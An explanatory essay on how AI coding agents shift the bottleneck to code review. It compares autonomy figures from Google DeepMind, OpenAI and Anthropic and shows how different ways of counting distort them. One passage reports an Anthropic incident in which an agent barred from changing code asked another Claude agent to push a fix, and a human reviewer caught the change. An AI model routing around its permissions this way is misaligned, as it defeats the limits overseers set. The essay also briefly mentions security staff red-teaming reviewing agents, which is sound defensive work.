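output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

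When human effort and AI input are both 1, output is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the AI input raises output to only 1.21, and no amount of AI can raise it above 1.26. Doubling both inputs doubles output.

Chen and Stratton's own simulation of the next five years follows similar logic. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These model results are not forecasts to rely on, but the gap shows how much a firm could hope to gain from faster review. Woodruff worries about how firms will speed up review. A company can make changes smaller and easier to understand, or it can let one model approve another's work, and a dashboard will show the same shorter approval time in both cases.

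Hiring is a slow remedy because 82.8% of the reviews in the data came from someone who already knew the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead for replacing human review with checks by agents. It calls the combination of agent-written code and compulsory human review unstable, because review becomes the next bottleneck and gives only an appearance of assurance. Chen and Stratton's results support the claim about the bottleneck but not the rest of the argument, since reviewers who send back many more changes are providing more than an appearance of assurance, and automated reviewers still miss many faults.

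### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The AI laboratories have handed over more of their own coding to AI than most firms have, and three of them published figures on this in autumn 2026. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google had earlier said that AI generates 75% of new code across the company, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*).

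The same change can count toward both figures. If a person tells an agent twice that it is on the wrong track and the agent then writes every line, the change counts as both written by AI and steered by a person. A change in the remaining 12%, which nobody had to steer, could still have had a human reviewer.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

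Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so the rate of unaided completion depends on their choices as well as on the agents. If they give better agents harder work, the rate can stay flat while the agents improve. A task that the agent didn't complete unaided isn't necessarily a failure, since the agent may have finished it after one hint.

### Who reviews Anthropic's changes

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. These figures don't measure human involvement. The growth in changes overloaded the company's source control, the software that stores a project's files and their history, so seven people built a replacement in five months.

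The two numbers may not be directly comparable. Willison (2026) describes the company's chart of daily merges, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The early September figure is seven times May's average, and the peak is twelve times. The unit being counted also changed. In May nearly all the merges were ordinary pull requests, but by mid-July "change requests" from Antique, Anthropic's new review system, had almost replaced them. If the new system encourages people and agents to submit work in smaller pieces, the count would rise faster than the amount of work.

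People can't be reading all of it closely. At five minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people who did nothing else. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, explains who does the reviewing instead. Clinton is the company's deputy head of information security, and the account predates the September figure. Claude then wrote about 80% of merged code, and review worked roughly as follows:

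1. When someone opens a pull request, several agents review it automatically. Each looks for one narrow kind of problem and can draw on records of past incidents. Ordinary code scanners post their findings too.
2. The risk of the code determines who can approve the change. Some entire codebases require strict human approval, while agents can approve changes to others.
3. The system logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample that favours riskier changes.
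4. Further tests look for violations of rules such as "user A can never read user B's data" and send some changes back for manual review.

At Anthropic, a person must at first approve a new reviewing agent's comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past the agent. People still read some changes, but much of their effort goes into deciding what agents may approve and checking whether those approvals are right.

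Clinton reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company made its agents prove that each finding was valid. The reviewers may have improved, but as with the comments in Chen and Stratton's data, the drafts may also have become weaker. The present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

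An incident at Anthropic shows why the company kept people involved at some steps. Its agent for investigating alerts can read logs, write documents and post messages, but can't change code. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human reviewer caught the change. Clinton concludes that an agent's limits have to cover which other agents it can contact.

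Anthropic says in its post that source control, builds and automated tests now hold it back, rather than coding. In June, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, had also named verification, code review and security as constraints, according to O'Reilly. Policy may explain the difference from Chen and Stratton's firms. Changes wait for people when a person must approve each one, but when agents approve most of them, the delay moves to the machines that store and test the code.

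### One day's work counted in three ways

A single team could produce, on the same day, both a figure like OpenAI's 46% and one like Google DeepMind's 12% of changes that needed no steering. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are more independent.

Suppose a team gives an agent ten tasks. Four are to watch training runs, and the agent completes all four alone without changing any code. The other six each lead to one merged change. The agent completes one of these alone and needs a person's hint on each of the other five.

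| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed unaided, similar to OpenAI's measure | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| Code changes that a person had to steer, similar to Google DeepMind's | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Changes merged, as at Anthropic | 6 |

If the next day the agent splits each coding task into five small changes, the team merges 30 changes instead of 6. The agent is no more independent, and the two percentages stay the same. If the team gives the agent ten more training runs to watch, the first percentage rises to 75% and the other two results don't change.

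None of these counts includes the time people spent. The five hints could have taken ten minutes altogether or filled an afternoon.
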